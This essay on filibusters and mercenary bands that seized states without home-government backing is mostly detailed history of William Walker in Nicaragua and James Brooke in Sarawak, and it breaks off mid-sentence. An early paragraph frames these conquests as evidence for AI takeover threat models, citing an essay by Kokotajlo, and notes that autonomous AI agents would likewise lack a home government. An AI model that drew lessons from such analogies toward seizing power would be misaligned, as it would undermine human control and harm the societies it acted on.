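# Filibusters, adventurers and mercenary bands that seized states without a home government behind them

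## What it means to seize a state without a home state

A few dozen or a few thousand armed outsiders have sometimes ended up governing a country that no government had sent them to take. Most such attempts failed, and some of the successes were brief. Others produced dynasties. Conquest usually draws on a treasury, a recruiting system and a chain of command at home, so it is puzzling that people without official access to any of these could take a country, and more puzzling that some of them kept it. Five cases carry most of the comparison:

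- William Walker, an American newspaper editor, landed in Nicaragua in June 1855, declared himself president in July 1856 and had lost the country by the spring of 1857, less than two years after he arrived.
- James Brooke, a former officer in the army of the English East India Company, became rajah of Sarawak, on the island of Borneo, in 1841, and his family ruled there until 1946, about 105 years.
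- Norman knights who hired themselves out in southern Italy gained their first lordship, Aversa, in 1030, and their successors ruled there and later in Sicily until 1194, some 164 years.
- The Catalan Company, a mercenary army mostly from the lands of the Crown of Aragon, took the Duchy of Athens in 1311 and held it until 1388, about 77 years.
- Francesco Sforza, a condottiere (an Italian military contractor who hired out his company under a written contract), made himself duke of Milan in 1450, and his family held the duchy for 49 years before the French drove them out, with brief returns after that.

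Writers on AI risk study small conquests for evidence on whether a group can take power while it is still much weaker than the society it takes over. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo used them to argue against a model of military takeover that he considered too simple. Bands with no government behind them are relevant to that debate because AI agents acting on their own behalf would also have no government behind them, and perhaps no society.

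### Filibusters, free companies and overlords

"Filibuster" comes from the Dutch *vrijbuiter*, meaning freebooter. May's *Manifest Destiny, William Walker, and U.S. Filibustering to Central America* (2006) defines filibusters as private military bodies that invade a country with which their own state is at peace, without their government's explicit or implicit consent. Historians use the word mainly for Americans in the 1850s, but May traces American filibustering back to the 1790s and also applies the term to other nationalities. One of his examples is Giuseppe Garibaldi, who marched on Rome in the 1860s without his government's permission.

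Free companies were bands of mercenaries in the twelfth to fourteenth centuries that answered to no government and lived by plunder when no one hired them. A mercenary usually enters a country as someone's employee and a filibuster as an invader, but Walker was arguably both. One side in a Nicaraguan civil war had hired him under a contract that called his soldiers "colonists" to get around American law.

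An overlord is a ruler to whom another ruler owes homage, tribute or formal obedience. Investiture is the overlord's formal grant of a title or territory. Recognition is acceptance by other governments that a ruler is lawful. A medieval captain sought it chiefly from a superior, whether a pope, an emperor or a king. By Walker's time, it came mostly from governments that agreed to deal with the new ruler but claimed no superiority over him.

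### Home state and home society

The metropole is the home country of a conqueror or a colony. The term covers both the home state and the home society, which often acted separately. The home state is the government of the country the conquerors came from, which may send, tolerate, disown or stop them. The home society is everyone else there who can be of use to them, including recruits, lenders, shippers, buyers, and people who will take in a beaten adventurer. A band without the backing of its home state can still have support from its home society.

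Walker found public support in the United States even though the Neutrality Act of 1818 made expeditions like his a crime. Macmillan's *Beyond America's Borders*, a US history textbook, says the federal government usually cracked down on filibusters because it feared they would harm its diplomacy over trade and territory. Yet American newspapers printed the street addresses of Walker's recruiting offices, and May found no paper that had refused a filibuster's advertisement because it promoted a crime. Supporters sold bonds for him. Two shipowners, Charles Morgan and Cornelius Garrison, agreed to carry reinforcements free of charge from New York, New Orleans and San Francisco in return for financial concessions from his government. After his enemies drove him out in 1857, he returned to the United States, gave speeches and organised new invasions.

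No government sent Walker, but he still had support from home. He left San Francisco with fifty-six men, by May's count, and could draw on the United States, a country of some thirty million people with regular steamship lines to Nicaragua. Most of what sustained his early success came from there rather than from the original fifty-six men.

A home government can disown a venture at the start and later accept the result. US law had forbidden Walker's expedition, but in May 1856 the US government recognised the regime he had created, and the Democratic Party endorsed his conquest in its platform that year.

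Lacking a home state also mattered more in some centuries than in others. Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), a review of Janice Thomson's book *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, sets out her argument that until about 1900 states were not the only legitimate source of force across borders. For some six centuries, mercenaries, merchant companies and filibusters were accepted parts of the international order. A subject might hold a licence to raid enemy shipping one year, lose it and become a pirate the next, and then receive an amnesty and a new licence. But 1900 marks the end of a slow change, and the United States had outlawed filibustering long before then, so "accepted" overstates Walker's legal position, though not his popularity.

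*Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman 2020) quotes the historian Robert Bartlett, who found that knights, clergy and merchants acting together, rather than royal governments, drove the typical expansion of the eleventh and twelfth centuries. Lacking a home state was therefore close to normal for a Norman knight who went to Italy without a commission from his duke, whereas it exposed Walker to arrest before he had left port.

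### Chartered companies and Cortés

The Dutch and English East India Companies also conquered with private money, and the English company eventually ruled a fifth of the world's population. They fall outside the class because each held a founding charter from a monarch or legislature. Phillips and Sharman call such chartered firms, which merchants and investors owned and ran for profit, company-states. The charter gave a company a monopoly of trade in certain goods across a region, which induced investors to carry the risk. It also gave the company powers that we now associate with governments. A company-state could found colonies, try civil and criminal cases, mint coins, collect taxes, keep an army and a navy, and make war and peace with non-European rulers.

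A charter did not guarantee obedience. Distance gave the companies' agents a great deal of freedom, and companies sometimes fought the states that had chartered them, as Laboratorium notes. But unlike a filibuster, a company could openly and lawfully sell shares at home and hold investors' capital for long periods, and its right to govern did not depend on one man's luck. Walker had to break the law to raise his men and money.

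Private finance and private soldiers are not enough to put a venture in this class. Spain's conquests in the Americas depended almost completely on both. In a passage that Phillips and Sharman quote, the historian Henry Kamen wrote that the crown used no Spanish army for conquest, and that small groups of adventurers did the work before the crown tried to bring them under control.

Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of the Aztec empire, is the hardest of these adventurers to classify, because for several years he had no valid permission for what he was doing. *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V* (Elliott, 1986) reconstructs the legal history. In October 1518 the governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, instructed Cortés to explore, trade and look for an earlier fleet, but did not allow him to settle. Velázquez was still waiting for his own licence to conquer, and Cortés hurried out of Cuba before it could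 arrive. After landing in Mexico in April 1519, his men constituted themselves as a Spanish town, Vera Cruz, which appointed Cortés its chief justice and captain of the royal army. On their reasoning, his authority now came from the king through the town, and Velázquez's orders had lapsed.

The argument was ingenious but dangerous, because until the king approved, Elliott writes, Cortés was "technically a traitor". *The First Letter from New Spain* (Schwaller and Nader 2014) publishes the company's petition of 20 June 1519, with short biographies of the 318 men who signed it and so risked charges of treason. To win the king's approval, Cortés sent two envoys to Spain with the royal fifth of the booty and all the gold and jewels that the Aztec ruler's messengers had brought him. In the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, of October 1520, he described Vera Cruz as "the town I had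 founded in your Majesty's name". He had meanwhile beaten an army twice the size of his own that Velázquez had sent after him.

Charles V named Cortés governor and captain general of New Spain on 15 October 1522, about three and a half years after the original disobedience. Until then Cortés had acted without authority, but always on behalf of a state that he hoped would accept his conquest. Once it had, it could also start taking the government of the country away from him. A second decree appointed four royal officials to assist him, and in 1525 the crown appointed a judge to investigate his conduct.

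The bands in the main cases took power for themselves, or at least held it in their own names first. This distinction is not perfectly clear. *Brunei* (1977), a historical study of the sultanate, records that Brooke received Sarawak as a reward for helping to end an insurrection there, and that in 1845 he also became a diplomatic agent to Brunei. But by then he had been rajah for four years, a position he owed to a sultan and not to the British government.

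### Five things such a ruler needs

Outsiders who had seized a country needed five things to keep it: armed men and a way to replace them, an income, local partners, recognition, and a way to pass power on. The comparison covers all five in each case. They are more a checklist than a theory, since a ruler could go without one of them for years, as Cortés did without recognition.

Replacing men comes first because battle, disease and desertion quickly wear down a small force. The size of the landing party probably matters less than the rate at which new recruits arrive. Commanders had other ways to add men, but they could not repeat them. Cortés, for instance, gained his ships' crews as soldiers when he destroyed the ships, as Elliott points out.

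Plunder may pay for a conquest, but governing requires money every year. According to Irwin's *The Pirate Controversy* (1955), when Brooke became rajah, British merchants assumed that he would soon ask for financial support, and the *Singapore Free Press* remarked that a private gentleman's means would not be enough. Rich backers did not solve this problem. Phillips and Sharman find that even the company-states, which could run ports and shipping networks at a profit, struggled to cover the cost of governing large populations.

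Local partners are people of the seized country who fight, govern or collect taxes for the newcomers. Phillips and Sharman argue that before the middle or late nineteenth century, Europeans in most cases lacked the military superiority to impose themselves on non-European peoples without such help. *How to Start an Empire* (2017), the Toynbee Prize Foundation's interview with the historian Steven Press, explains that Brooke held Sarawak by agreement with the sultan of Brunei. May doubts that Walker would have invaded Central America without the invitation from Nicaragua's Liberals. Partners could also turn against the newcomers, as in June 1856, when Walker's figurehead president and his minister of war both broke with him and called for his overthrow.

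The value of recognition is harder to judge. It could make a new ruler safer to trade with or lend to, and it might deprive a neighbour of a pretext for attack. But Walker had American recognition in May 1856 and was out of Nicaragua about a year later, so recognition was no substitute for soldiers or for allies inside the country.

The last need is succession. Chartered companies had an advantage here that no adventurer could match, because a corporation carries on when its directors die. A captain who rules through his personal hold over a band of soldiers has to find an heir whom the soldiers, the local partners and any overlord will all accept. The Brookes kept power within their family for a century, while Walker lost Nicaragua before he needed a successor.

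## William Walker in Nicaragua, 1855–1857

Nicaragua was Walker's second attempt to found a state. In June 1853 he sailed to Guaymas, a port in north-western Mexico, hoping for a land grant in Sonora, where he proposed to settle Americans as a guard against Apache raids. When the prefect would not let him travel inland, he went home, sold certificates redeemable in Sonoran land, and set out again in October with forty-five men and no permission from Mexico. Walker concedes in his 1860 memoir, *The War in Nicaragua*, that he landed at La Paz, on the thinly populated peninsula of Lower California, because he had too few men for Sonora. He proclaimed a republic there with himself as president. In January 1854 he announced that it included Sonora, which he never controlled.

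No Mexican party had asked Walker to come. Food and water were scarce, Mexican forces stayed close to his column, and he had several of his own men shot for plotting to desert. On 8 May 1854 the last of the expedition crossed the border and gave up their arms to an American officer. That October a federal court in California tried Walker for waging an illegal war. Two of his associates had already been convicted on similar charges, and the judge summed up the evidence against him, but the jury acquitted him after eight minutes.

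### The Neutrality Act and the Cole contracts

The Neutrality Act of 1818 made it a crime to prepare or launch a military expedition from American soil against a country at peace with the United States. It also forbade people in the United States to enlist in a foreign army or hire others to do so. Presidents and federal courts had a duty to stop such ventures, as May points out, but prosecutors still had to persuade a jury to convict.

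Walker went back to editing a newspaper. One of its owners, Byron Cole, kept urging him to forget Sonora and try Nicaragua, where a civil war had just begun. In May 1854 about fifty-four exiles had landed at the port of Realejo and started a revolt against President Fruto Chamorro. Chamorro had banished their leaders and was replacing the constitution with one that gave the executive more power. Many people joined the revolt, and within weeks the rebels had a rival government in León under Francisco Castellón. They called themselves Democrats, though English-language histories often call them Liberals. Chamorro's party, the Legitimists, held Granada, on Lake Nicaragua.

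Cole sold his share of the paper, sailed south in August 1854 and came back with a contract in which Castellón authorised him to engage 300 men for military service, at a monthly wage and with land at the end of the campaign. Walker refused to act on it because it plainly broke the 1818 Act, and told Cole to get a contract of colonisation instead. Cole sailed again, and on 29 December 1854 Castellón signed a grant under which 300 American colonists would settle in Nicaragua with a guaranteed, permanent right to bear arms. The grant dropped the monthly wage and increased the promised land from 21,000 acres to 52,000.

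The new wording gave federal officers a reason to leave Walker alone. He showed the grant to the US district attorney in San Francisco, who found nothing illegal in it. According to Walker's memoir, he also met General John Wool, the army commander on the Pacific coast, on a wharf just before his steamer left, and Wool shook his hand and wished him success. Walker is the only source for the handshake, and he wrote the memoir while preparing to invade Central America again, so it suited him to show that the authorities had approved the first voyage.

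Walker turned down a more generous 500-man contract that another Democratic leader, Máximo Jerez, had given to an American agent. He thought it legally weaker than the Castellón grant and doubted that Jerez had the authority to make it.

Lack of money nearly kept the expedition from leaving San Francisco. Walker mentions a thousand dollars from one banker there, and he chartered the *Vesta*, a leaky twenty-nine-year-old brig. The sheriff seized her for her owner's debts and locked up her sails. Then a federal marshal served a writ over the unpaid provisions, and a revenue cutter anchored astern to keep her in port. Walker settled with the creditors but could barely cover the sheriff's costs of just over $300, so he obtained the sails without telling the sheriff that the marshal's claim had lapsed. Sailors from the revenue cutter came aboard at night and rigged them while the passengers kept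 the sheriff's guard in the cabin. A tug pulled the *Vesta* out to sea shortly after midnight on 4 May 1855. Walker counted fifty-eight passengers, while the historian May gives fifty-six.

### From Realejo to Granada

Walker and his men landed at Realejo on 16 June. By then the Democrats were losing. Honduras, their ally, had called its troops home to face an invasion backed by Guatemala, and Castellón's government held little beyond the west. Chamorro had died in March, but his party had recovered the east and the south. Castellón made Walker a colonel, and the Americans became Nicaraguan citizens and formed a separate unit called the American Phalanx.

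Walker wanted to fight in the south, along the transit road, the short overland link in a steamship route between New York and San Francisco. Every ship brought hundreds of Americans who would travel the road, and some might enlist. Castellón promised him 200 Nicaraguan soldiers, but accounts of how many went range from ten to 110. On 29 June Walker's force attacked Rivas, a town near the road, and lost. The commander of the Nicaraguan troops deserted, Walker's two senior officers died in the fighting, and the survivors escaped by sea.

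Castellón now wanted the Phalanx in León to protect his capital. Walker disobeyed and sailed south again in August, this time with José María Valle, a leader of the original 1854 landing, and Valle's Nicaraguan volunteers. On 3 September the Legitimists attacked them at Virgin Bay, where the transit road met the lake, and lost. The victory gave Walker the road and brought in recruits. Castellón died of cholera a few days later, leaving Walker with a weaker employer. On 3 October a steamer from San Francisco landed thirty-five more men.

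The Legitimist general, Ponciano Corral, expected a fight for the road, but Walker went around him by water. His men took possession of *La Virgen*, one of the American company's lake steamers, loaded it with Americans and Nicaraguan Democrats, and landed above Granada in the dark. On 13 October they took the city, the Legitimist capital, almost without resistance. Walker's unit had landed less than four months earlier with fewer than sixty Americans, and its success depended on Valle's volunteers, the company's steamer and Corral's army being elsewhere.

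### Hostages, a puppet president and an execution

Corral still had an army and could probably have besieged Granada, but the city was home to the leading Legitimist families, and Walker held it. When Legitimist soldiers fired on a lake steamer and killed American travellers, Walker had the Legitimist minister Mateo Mayorga, a prisoner, shot in reprisal. He let Corral know that the other prisoners would be punished for further attacks. Corral came to Granada and signed a peace agreement on 23 October.

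The treaty set up a coalition. Patricio Rivas, an elderly official whom neither party greatly feared, became president, Corral minister of war and Walker commander-in-chief. Walker was nominally a subordinate, but he commanded the only army left in the capital, and Rivas had no soldiers of his own. Walker could also now issue decrees under a Nicaraguan president's signature. On 23 November, for example, Rivas offered 250 acres to any single American who settled in the country and 350 to a family.

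Corral lasted about two weeks in office. Walker's men intercepted letters in which he asked friends in Honduras for help against the Americans, and Walker had him tried for treason. Ninety-three people signed a petition to spare his life, but Walker had him shot on 8 November 1855. The execution removed the one man who could have rallied the Legitimist army, but it also gave every other Nicaraguan partner reason to distrust a coalition with Walker. One of the petitioners, Román Rivas, later gathered about sixty men at the mouth of the San Juan River and took them upstream with more than a hundred muskets to fight Walker.

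Walker was just as harsh with American rivals. Henry Kinney, who claimed land on Nicaragua's Caribbean coast under a grant from the Mosquito king, offered to recognise Walker as commander of the army if Walker recognised him as governor of the Mosquito territory. In his reply, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *V. Walker's Surrender to Paulding in 1857*, Walker mocked Kinney's titles and threatened him.

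### The Transit Company

Before the transcontinental railway, a traveller from New York to California could sail to the mouth of the San Juan River, take a steamer upriver, cross Lake Nicaragua, ride a coach over the last strip of land and board another ship on the Pacific. The Accessory Transit Company ran the Nicaraguan part of the route under a government charter. The shipping magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt had founded the company, but his former associates Morgan and Garrison, the shipowners who gave Walker's recruits free passage, had contested his control of it.

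The company let Walker bring in soldiers as ordinary passengers. It also brought him money. Soon after he took Granada, an agent of Garrison's lent him $20,000, when he had recently struggled to find $300. Morgan and Garrison wanted the route for themselves. On 18 February 1856 Rivas signed a decree revoking the company's charter for failure to meet its obligations, and the government gave the concession to the two men.

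The bargain looks reckless in hindsight, because it made an enemy of Vanderbilt, who had been neutral and was more powerful than Morgan and Garrison. Vanderbilt had just regained the company that Walker was confiscating. He stopped its ships from sailing to Nicaragua and sent weapons and supplies to the Central American governments. Still, Walker may have had little choice, because he needed men immediately and Morgan and Garrison were the ones offering them free passage.

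Morgan and Garrison ran steamers of their own, and recruits from San Francisco and New Orleans kept arriving through 1856 despite Vanderbilt's efforts to close the route. Vanderbilt did more damage in December, when his agent Sylvanus Spencer led Costa Rican soldiers down the San Juan. They seized the river steamers at Punta Arenas, by the river's mouth, then the forts upstream, and finally gained control of the lake. Recruits from New York and New Orleans could still reach the coast but could no longer get to Walker. A relief force under Colonel Lockridge spent the early months of 1857 trying to fight its way up the river before giving up.

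### War, cholera and recognition

Costa Rica had been the first to act against Walker. Its president, Juan Rafael Mora, warned Central Americans against the filibusters in November 1855, and his government declared war at the end of February 1856. Walker sent 240 men into Costa Rica, in one German, one French and two American companies. The Costa Ricans routed them at Santa Rosa on 20 March. Mora then marched into Nicaragua. His soldiers killed several unarmed Americans at Virgin Bay and occupied Rivas. Walker attacked Mora there on 11 April, lost about a quarter of the men he had brought, and withdrew.

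A cholera outbreak in Mora's army saved Walker. The retreating soldiers carried the disease home to Costa Rica, where, by one count, it killed 9,615 people in ten weeks, out of a population of roughly 100,000.

The Juan Santamaría museum in Costa Rica, named after a drummer who fought at Rivas, blames Walker for the cholera outbreak. It says he had the bodies of his dead thrown into the town's wells before he left, to poison the water. He may have done so, but this is weak evidence that he caused the epidemic, because corpses spread cholera only if the dead were carrying it. The disease was already in Nicaragua and had killed Castellón the previous September. Mora blamed Nicaragua's climate for the loss of a thousand of his soldiers, according to Scroggs (1974), the Spanish edition of a 1916 history of Walker and his backers.

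While Mora's army was going home, Walker had a diplomatic success. The US minister in Nicaragua, John Wheeler, had dealt with the Rivas government from its first weeks, but officials in Washington had refused to receive its first envoy, an American adventurer named Parker French. In May 1856 President Franklin Pierce recognised the government by receiving its second envoy, a Nicaraguan priest named Agustín Vigil. May describes a pro-Walker meeting in New York that month so large that the organisers had to hold a second one outside the hall.

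The recognition was of a government led by Rivas, and about three weeks later Rivas was gone.

### President Walker

In June 1856 Walker went to León and pressed for an election that would make him president. Rivas and several ministers broke with him and fled. Walker named a replacement for Rivas, then held and won an election in which practically only his own side took part. He took office on 12 July. Wheeler recognised the new administration, but the US government never did.

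Walker had until then governed through people who had their own followers. He now ruled in his own name and set about transferring the country's land to Americans. One decree confiscated the estates of Nicaraguans who opposed him. Another required owners to register their titles, which favoured newcomers familiar with American practice over families whose papers were old or missing.

On 22 September Walker repealed the laws against slavery. He spends a whole chapter of his memoir defending the decree, presenting slave labour as the way to fix white settlers on the land and break the power of people of mixed race, who made up most of the population. The chapter also appeals to the American South for support. Walker thought the decree would work against annexation by the United States, so it was not a step towards making Nicaragua a slave state of the Union. Scroggs also concluded that Walker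 did not want to hand his conquests to the United States. The war ended before slavery could take hold.

### The coalition closes in

Guatemala had sent 500 men in May and El Salvador 700 in June. They reached León in July, and Jerez, who had once tried to hire Americans himself, fought on their side. In September a Nicaraguan force repelled an attack on a ranch at San Jacinto. Byron Cole, who had negotiated the contracts that brought Walker to the country, was among the dead.

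The allies then occupied Masaya, a day's march from Granada. When Walker left the capital to attack them in October, about 700 Legitimists entered it, and he had to turn back and retake it. In a second attack on Masaya in November, he lost 35% of the men engaged. He did not have enough soldiers to hold one city while attacking another.

Walker decided to abandon Granada and destroy it. He gave the job to Charles Frederick Henningsen, a European-born professional soldier who had joined him in October and become a brigadier general. The allies attacked while Henningsen's men were burning the city and trapped them in the ruins for weeks, where they suffered from cholera and typhus. By the time a relief party landed from the lake in December, 57% of the garrison were casualties. Walker's memoir defends the destruction as just and good policy. Burning Granada denied the allies a base, but it also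 destroyed the home of much of Nicaragua's upper class, which gave Legitimists little reason ever to deal with him again.

Walker concentrated his remaining forces at Rivas. Scroggs counts 919 men there at the start, with forty more arriving from California in February 1857 and seventy in March. The allies surrounded the town, and Mora offered free passage home to anyone who deserted. For more than a month the garrison lived mainly on horse and mule meat, sugar and chocolate. Some men deserted by going out to pick mangoes and letting the enemy capture them, so those who cared about their reputations stopped going near the trees.

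On 1 May 1857 Walker surrendered to Charles Henry Davis, commander of the US warship *St Mary's*, rather than to the Central Americans. Davis had arranged the terms and promised the filibusters safe passage. He had only general instructions to protect American lives and property, but the Navy Department later approved nearly everything he had done. The garrison had food for two or three days, but lack of ammunition had not forced the surrender, since Henningsen's men threw 55,000 cartridges and 1,500 pounds of powder down the wells before they left.

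Of the 463 people who surrendered, only 164 were officers and soldiers fit for duty. Another 173 were sick, wounded or caring for patients, 86 were civilian employees and armed civilians, and 40 were Nicaraguan soldiers. Walker had rejected terms that would leave him a prisoner and secured a separate exit for himself and 16 officers. He rode off to the coast while Henningsen read his farewell order to the troops, and many of them never forgave him. House Divided records that when 138 refugees reached New York in June, they accused him of deserting them. Walker was in the city and chose not to reply.

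### Henningsen's figures

Most numbers for the whole war come from Henningsen, who put the number of men who enlisted with Walker at 2,518 and reported what happened to them. The remainder and the percentages below are calculated from his count and the number who surrendered.

| What happened | Men | Share of 2,518 |
|---|---|---|
| Died in battle or of disease | 1,000 | 40% |
| Deserted | 700 | 28% |
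| Discharged | 250 | 10% |
| Captured | 80 | 3% |
| Surrendered at Rivas | 463 | 18% |
| Unaccounted for | about 25 | 1% |

Death, desertion and capture together took 1,780 men, or 71%. Walker's army never had more than 1,200 effective soldiers at once, so he had to replace almost his entire force. Over the twenty-two and a half months between landing and surrender, he enlisted about 112 men a month and lost about ninety, including those he discharged. During the siege of Rivas he lost some 140 a month and received fewer than thirty, a rate no commander could have sustained for long, even with skilled marksmen.

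Henningsen put the forces against Walker at 17,800, of whom 11,550 came from the neighbouring states and the rest from Nicaragua. He estimated that 5,860 of them, or 33%, were killed or wounded, and did not try to count deaths from disease. Among Walker's men, 34% were killed or wounded. They inflicted almost seven casualties for each one they suffered, but the coalition could bear its losses because it had seven times as many men.

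Scroggs thinks Henningsen's numbers are the best available, because Henningsen was an experienced soldier with nothing to gain by overstating the enemy's numbers or understating his own side's. But he was Walker's own general, explaining a defeat to an American public that might pay for another attempt, and long odds made the defeat look honourable. His enlistment total is fairly reliable, since it fits a report attributed to Walker's adjutant general that lists 2,288 soldiers up to 24 February 1857, excluding Nicaraguans, civilian employees and volunteers. Nothing comparable supports his figure of 17,800, and Scroggs himself guesses that the allies lost only four or five times as many men as Walker. Other contemporaries gave much less plausible figures. A French writer who visited soon afterwards claimed that 14,000 filibusters had died in Nicaragua.

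### How much support did he have, and what brought him down?

Scroggs finds that opposition to Walker came at first mainly from the upper classes. Poorer Nicaraguans feared conscription more than they feared foreigners, and Walker, unlike the local generals, did not force them into his army. They turned against him when his mounted foragers began taking their horses, cattle and food, which could leave a family hungry. Nicaraguan armies took food too, but a local soldier could live on plantains and maize tortillas, while an American expected meat every day.

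Michel Gobat, a later historian, puts more emphasis on the welcome Walker received. The University of Pittsburgh's description of his book *Empire by Invitation* says that Walker had strong early support from liberal Nicaraguans who hoped for democracy and progress on the American model. By Gobat's account, some 12,000 colonists followed, including moral reformers, before the project turned into a reign of terror. That figure is hard to reconcile with the older work of Scroggs, who dismissed a contemporary claim that about 10,500 adventurers had left for Nicaragua as a gross exaggeration. Gobat counts settlers as well as soldiers, so the two historians could both be right about the groups they describe, but the gap is wide.

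May also notes that many liberal-minded Central Americans had admired the United States as a democratic model and a counterweight to Britain before Walker came. None of the three supports the view that a few dozen riflemen took the country alone, but they differ over how deep Nicaraguan support for Walker went. Walker's memoir is a poor source on this question because it treats nearly every Nicaraguan who helped him as evidence of popular consent. Better evidence that some of the support was real is that forty Nicaraguan soldiers who had not been conscripted stayed with him at Rivas even while starving. But Henningsen estimated that more than 6,000 of their countrymen were on the other side.

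Slavery probably contributed least to Walker's fall. Costa Rica declared war nearly seven months before his slavery decree, and Guatemalan and Salvadoran troops were already in Nicaragua when he issued it. The decree therefore could not have caused the coalition, though it gave his enemies another reason to keep fighting. Scroggs and Gobat both reject the idea that the whole venture was a slaveholders' plot. Scroggs points to the Northerners and Europeans among Walker's officers, and Gobat holds that most of his followers came from the North. Their view seems right for 1855, but by late 1856 Walker was openly courting the South, and the beliefs most of his followers had held when they sailed mattered less.

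Vanderbilt helped defeat Walker, but he depended on Costa Rican troops. His first move, stopping his ships, hurt Walker without crippling him. The loss of the river in December did more damage because it cut off most of Walker's recruits. Vanderbilt's agent, Spencer, needed Costa Rican soldiers to take the steamers and forts, and a Costa Rican army to hold them. After the surrender, many Americans still consoled themselves that Walker had lost only because of three of their own countrymen, Vanderbilt, Spencer and Davis.

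The neighbours' armies therefore look like the most important cause. According to May, the neighbours intervened because they feared that Walker would conquer them next. Without their armies, a blockade would have left him short of men but still in possession of the country. Their victory was not certain even in the last weeks. Scroggs repeats a remark attributed to the Costa Rican general José Joaquín Mora, the president's brother, that cholera and the coming rains would have broken up the allied army within twenty days if Walker had held out. The remark is hearsay, and the garrison had almost nothing left to eat, but the besiegers were also losing men to disease.

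Horace Greeley's *New York Tribune*, hostile to Walker throughout, attributed his success to a people so exhausted by civil war that they wanted peace on any terms. That explains his victory in October 1855 quite well. The following year he lost the support of the Democrats who had hired him and drove the Legitimists to ally with them, so the division that had let him take power no longer protected him.

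### The last expeditions

Walker, whom the US government had rescued in May, came home to cheering crowds and began recruiting again. In November 1857 he landed near the mouth of the San Juan with a new force. Commodore Hiram Paulding of the US Navy, who had carried sick survivors of the first expedition to New York that summer, put men ashore in December and arrested him. President James Buchanan told Congress the same month that filibustering damaged American interests.

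Walker tried once more in mid-1860, a few months after finishing his memoir, which he dedicated to his old comrades in the hope of meeting them again in Nicaragua. He had become a Catholic the year before, and many Central Americans suspected that he had done it to win them over. This time he landed in Honduras. Captain Nowell Salmon of the Royal Navy arrested him and handed him to the Honduran authorities, and a firing squad shot him at Trujillo on 12 September, when he was thirty-six.

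## The Brooke rajahs of Sarawak, 1841–1946

James Brooke had ruled Sarawak for nineteen years when a Honduran firing squad shot William Walker in 1860. Each man had entered a foreign civil war with a small party of his countrymen and received office from the side he helped. But Brooke restored the defeated local chiefs to office, and the Royal Navy fought for him, whereas the US Navy arrested Walker.

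Brooke was the son of an East India Company official and had served in the Company's army until a severe wound in Burma in 1825 led him to resign. According to Wright's *Raja James Brooke and Sarawak* (1972), his father died in 1835 and left him £30,000, part of which he spent on a schooner, the *Royalist*. Her six six-pounder guns and the white ensign of the Royal Yacht Squadron made her look like a small warship, as the history website British Empire notes. In May 1839 Brooke reached Singapore, where the governor asked him to call on Raja Muda Hasim, a prince of Brunei who had helped some shipwrecked British sailors.

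### A province in return for ending a rebellion

Sarawak was then the southernmost province of the sultanate of Brunei, about 3,000 square miles around the village of Kuching and its river. Its Malay chiefs had rebelled against an extortionate governor, Makota. Hasim, the sultan's uncle, had come to suppress the revolt but had made no progress. The fighting had also disrupted exports of antimony ore, which Singapore merchants wanted.

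The fullest account of what followed is Baring-Gould and Bampfylde's *A History of Sarawak under Its Two White Rajahs 1839-1908* (1909). The two writers take the family's side throughout, because one had been a Sarawak official and Brooke's nephew gave them the state's papers. By their account, Brooke came back in August 1840, found the war dragging on and twice announced he was leaving. The second time, Hasim offered him the government and trade of the province if he would stay and take command.

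Brooke went upriver with ten of his crew and two guns to join a force of Malays, Dayaks and Chinese. After some bombardment and almost no bloodshed, the rebel chiefs agreed to talk. They laid down their arms on the understanding that Brooke would be rajah and would restrain the Brunei nobles. Hasim wanted to execute the chiefs and relented only when Brooke got up to leave.

Hasim then delayed keeping his promise. He offered Brooke a paper that only allowed him to live and trade in Sarawak, and took a shipload of Brooke's goods in exchange for antimony he never delivered. Makota, who stood to lose most, invited 2,500 Iban warriors to plunder the people upriver. The Iban, whom the British called Sea Dayaks, were the region's most warlike people. Hasim called the warriors back only after Brooke had prepared his ships for action. When Makota tried to poison Brooke's interpreter, Brooke loaded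 the *Royalist*'s guns, brought her broadside to bear and went ashore with an armed party. The Malays rallied to him, and nobody supported Makota. On 24 September 1841 Hasim declared Brooke rajah and governor.

Hasim gave way to Brooke because he faced a loaded broadside and subjects who preferred Brooke. The sultan had no direct part in the transfer of power until the following year, so his gratitude explains rather little. Most biographies tell a simpler story, in which a grateful sultan rewarded Brooke for putting down a rebellion. Wadley (2013) summarises that version in *Power and Prowess*, a review of a book by the political scientist J. H. Walker.

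Sarawak Tribune's *Agreement Between James Brooke and Pangeran Muda Hassim* gives the terms on which Hasim transferred the government of Sarawak, its revenues and its future liabilities to Brooke. In return Brooke was to pay $1,000 a year to the sultan, $1,000 to Hasim, and $300, $150 and $100 to the holders of three Malay offices, or $2,550 in all. He promised to respect Malay laws and customs for ever. The sultan and Hasim were to support him against intrigue from inside or outside the province.

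In the summer of 1842 Brooke sailed to Brunei and got the sultan's confirmation, with an added clause forbidding him to give Sarawak away without the sultan's consent. Hasim had the document read out in Kuching on 18 September. He drew his sword and offered to split the skull of anyone who objected, while his brothers danced around Makota with drawn daggers. The Sarawak Government's *The Brooke Era* dates Brooke's installation to that day, which is why some histories begin his reign in 1841 and others in 1842.

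### Governing through former rebels

Early in his rule, Brooke dismissed the chiefs Brunei had appointed and reinstated the Malay *datus*, or titled chiefs, who had led the rebellion. They owed him their lives, and he needed people who could collect taxes and settle disputes. The senior chief, Patinggi Ali, died fighting for him in 1844. Two of Ali's grandsons still held high office in 1909.

Brooke's new laws were short. People could trade and work as they pleased, except that the rajah kept the antimony for himself. Taxes were to be fixed in advance, and only the three *datus* carrying the governor's seal could collect them from the Dayaks. He kept most of the existing legal code, which he thought fair enough on paper.

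J. H. Walker's *Power and Prowess* explains the dynasty through this kind of partnership. According to LibraryThing's page on the book, Walker treats Brooke as the head of a Bornean coalition and a "man of prowess", whose power among Malays, Ibans and Bidayuh (the inland people the British called Land Dayaks) had ritual sources in their own cultures. Local people also partly created his role to suit their own aims, according to a note on the book at Literal. Anthropologists call such an outsider a stranger-king.

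The events of 1841 fit the view that local leaders chose Brooke well, since the rebels made his rule a condition of their surrender. Later testimony is weaker evidence. In 1855 the leading chiefs told the British consul, Spenser St John, that they had chosen Brooke and owed the sultan nothing, but by then Brooke employed them and St John was his friend.

Few Europeans took part. Baring-Gould and Bampfylde write of "but a handful of white men" in the whole state in 1857. Some joined very young, such as James Brooke Cruickshank, the rajah's godson, who started at about fifteen and eventually ran one of the state's administrative divisions. Charles Brooke, the rajah's nephew and later the second rajah, arrived in 1852 after ten years in the Royal Navy. Officers like these manned wooden forts on the main rivers alongside Malay officials, on whom they depended for information and often for their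 lives.

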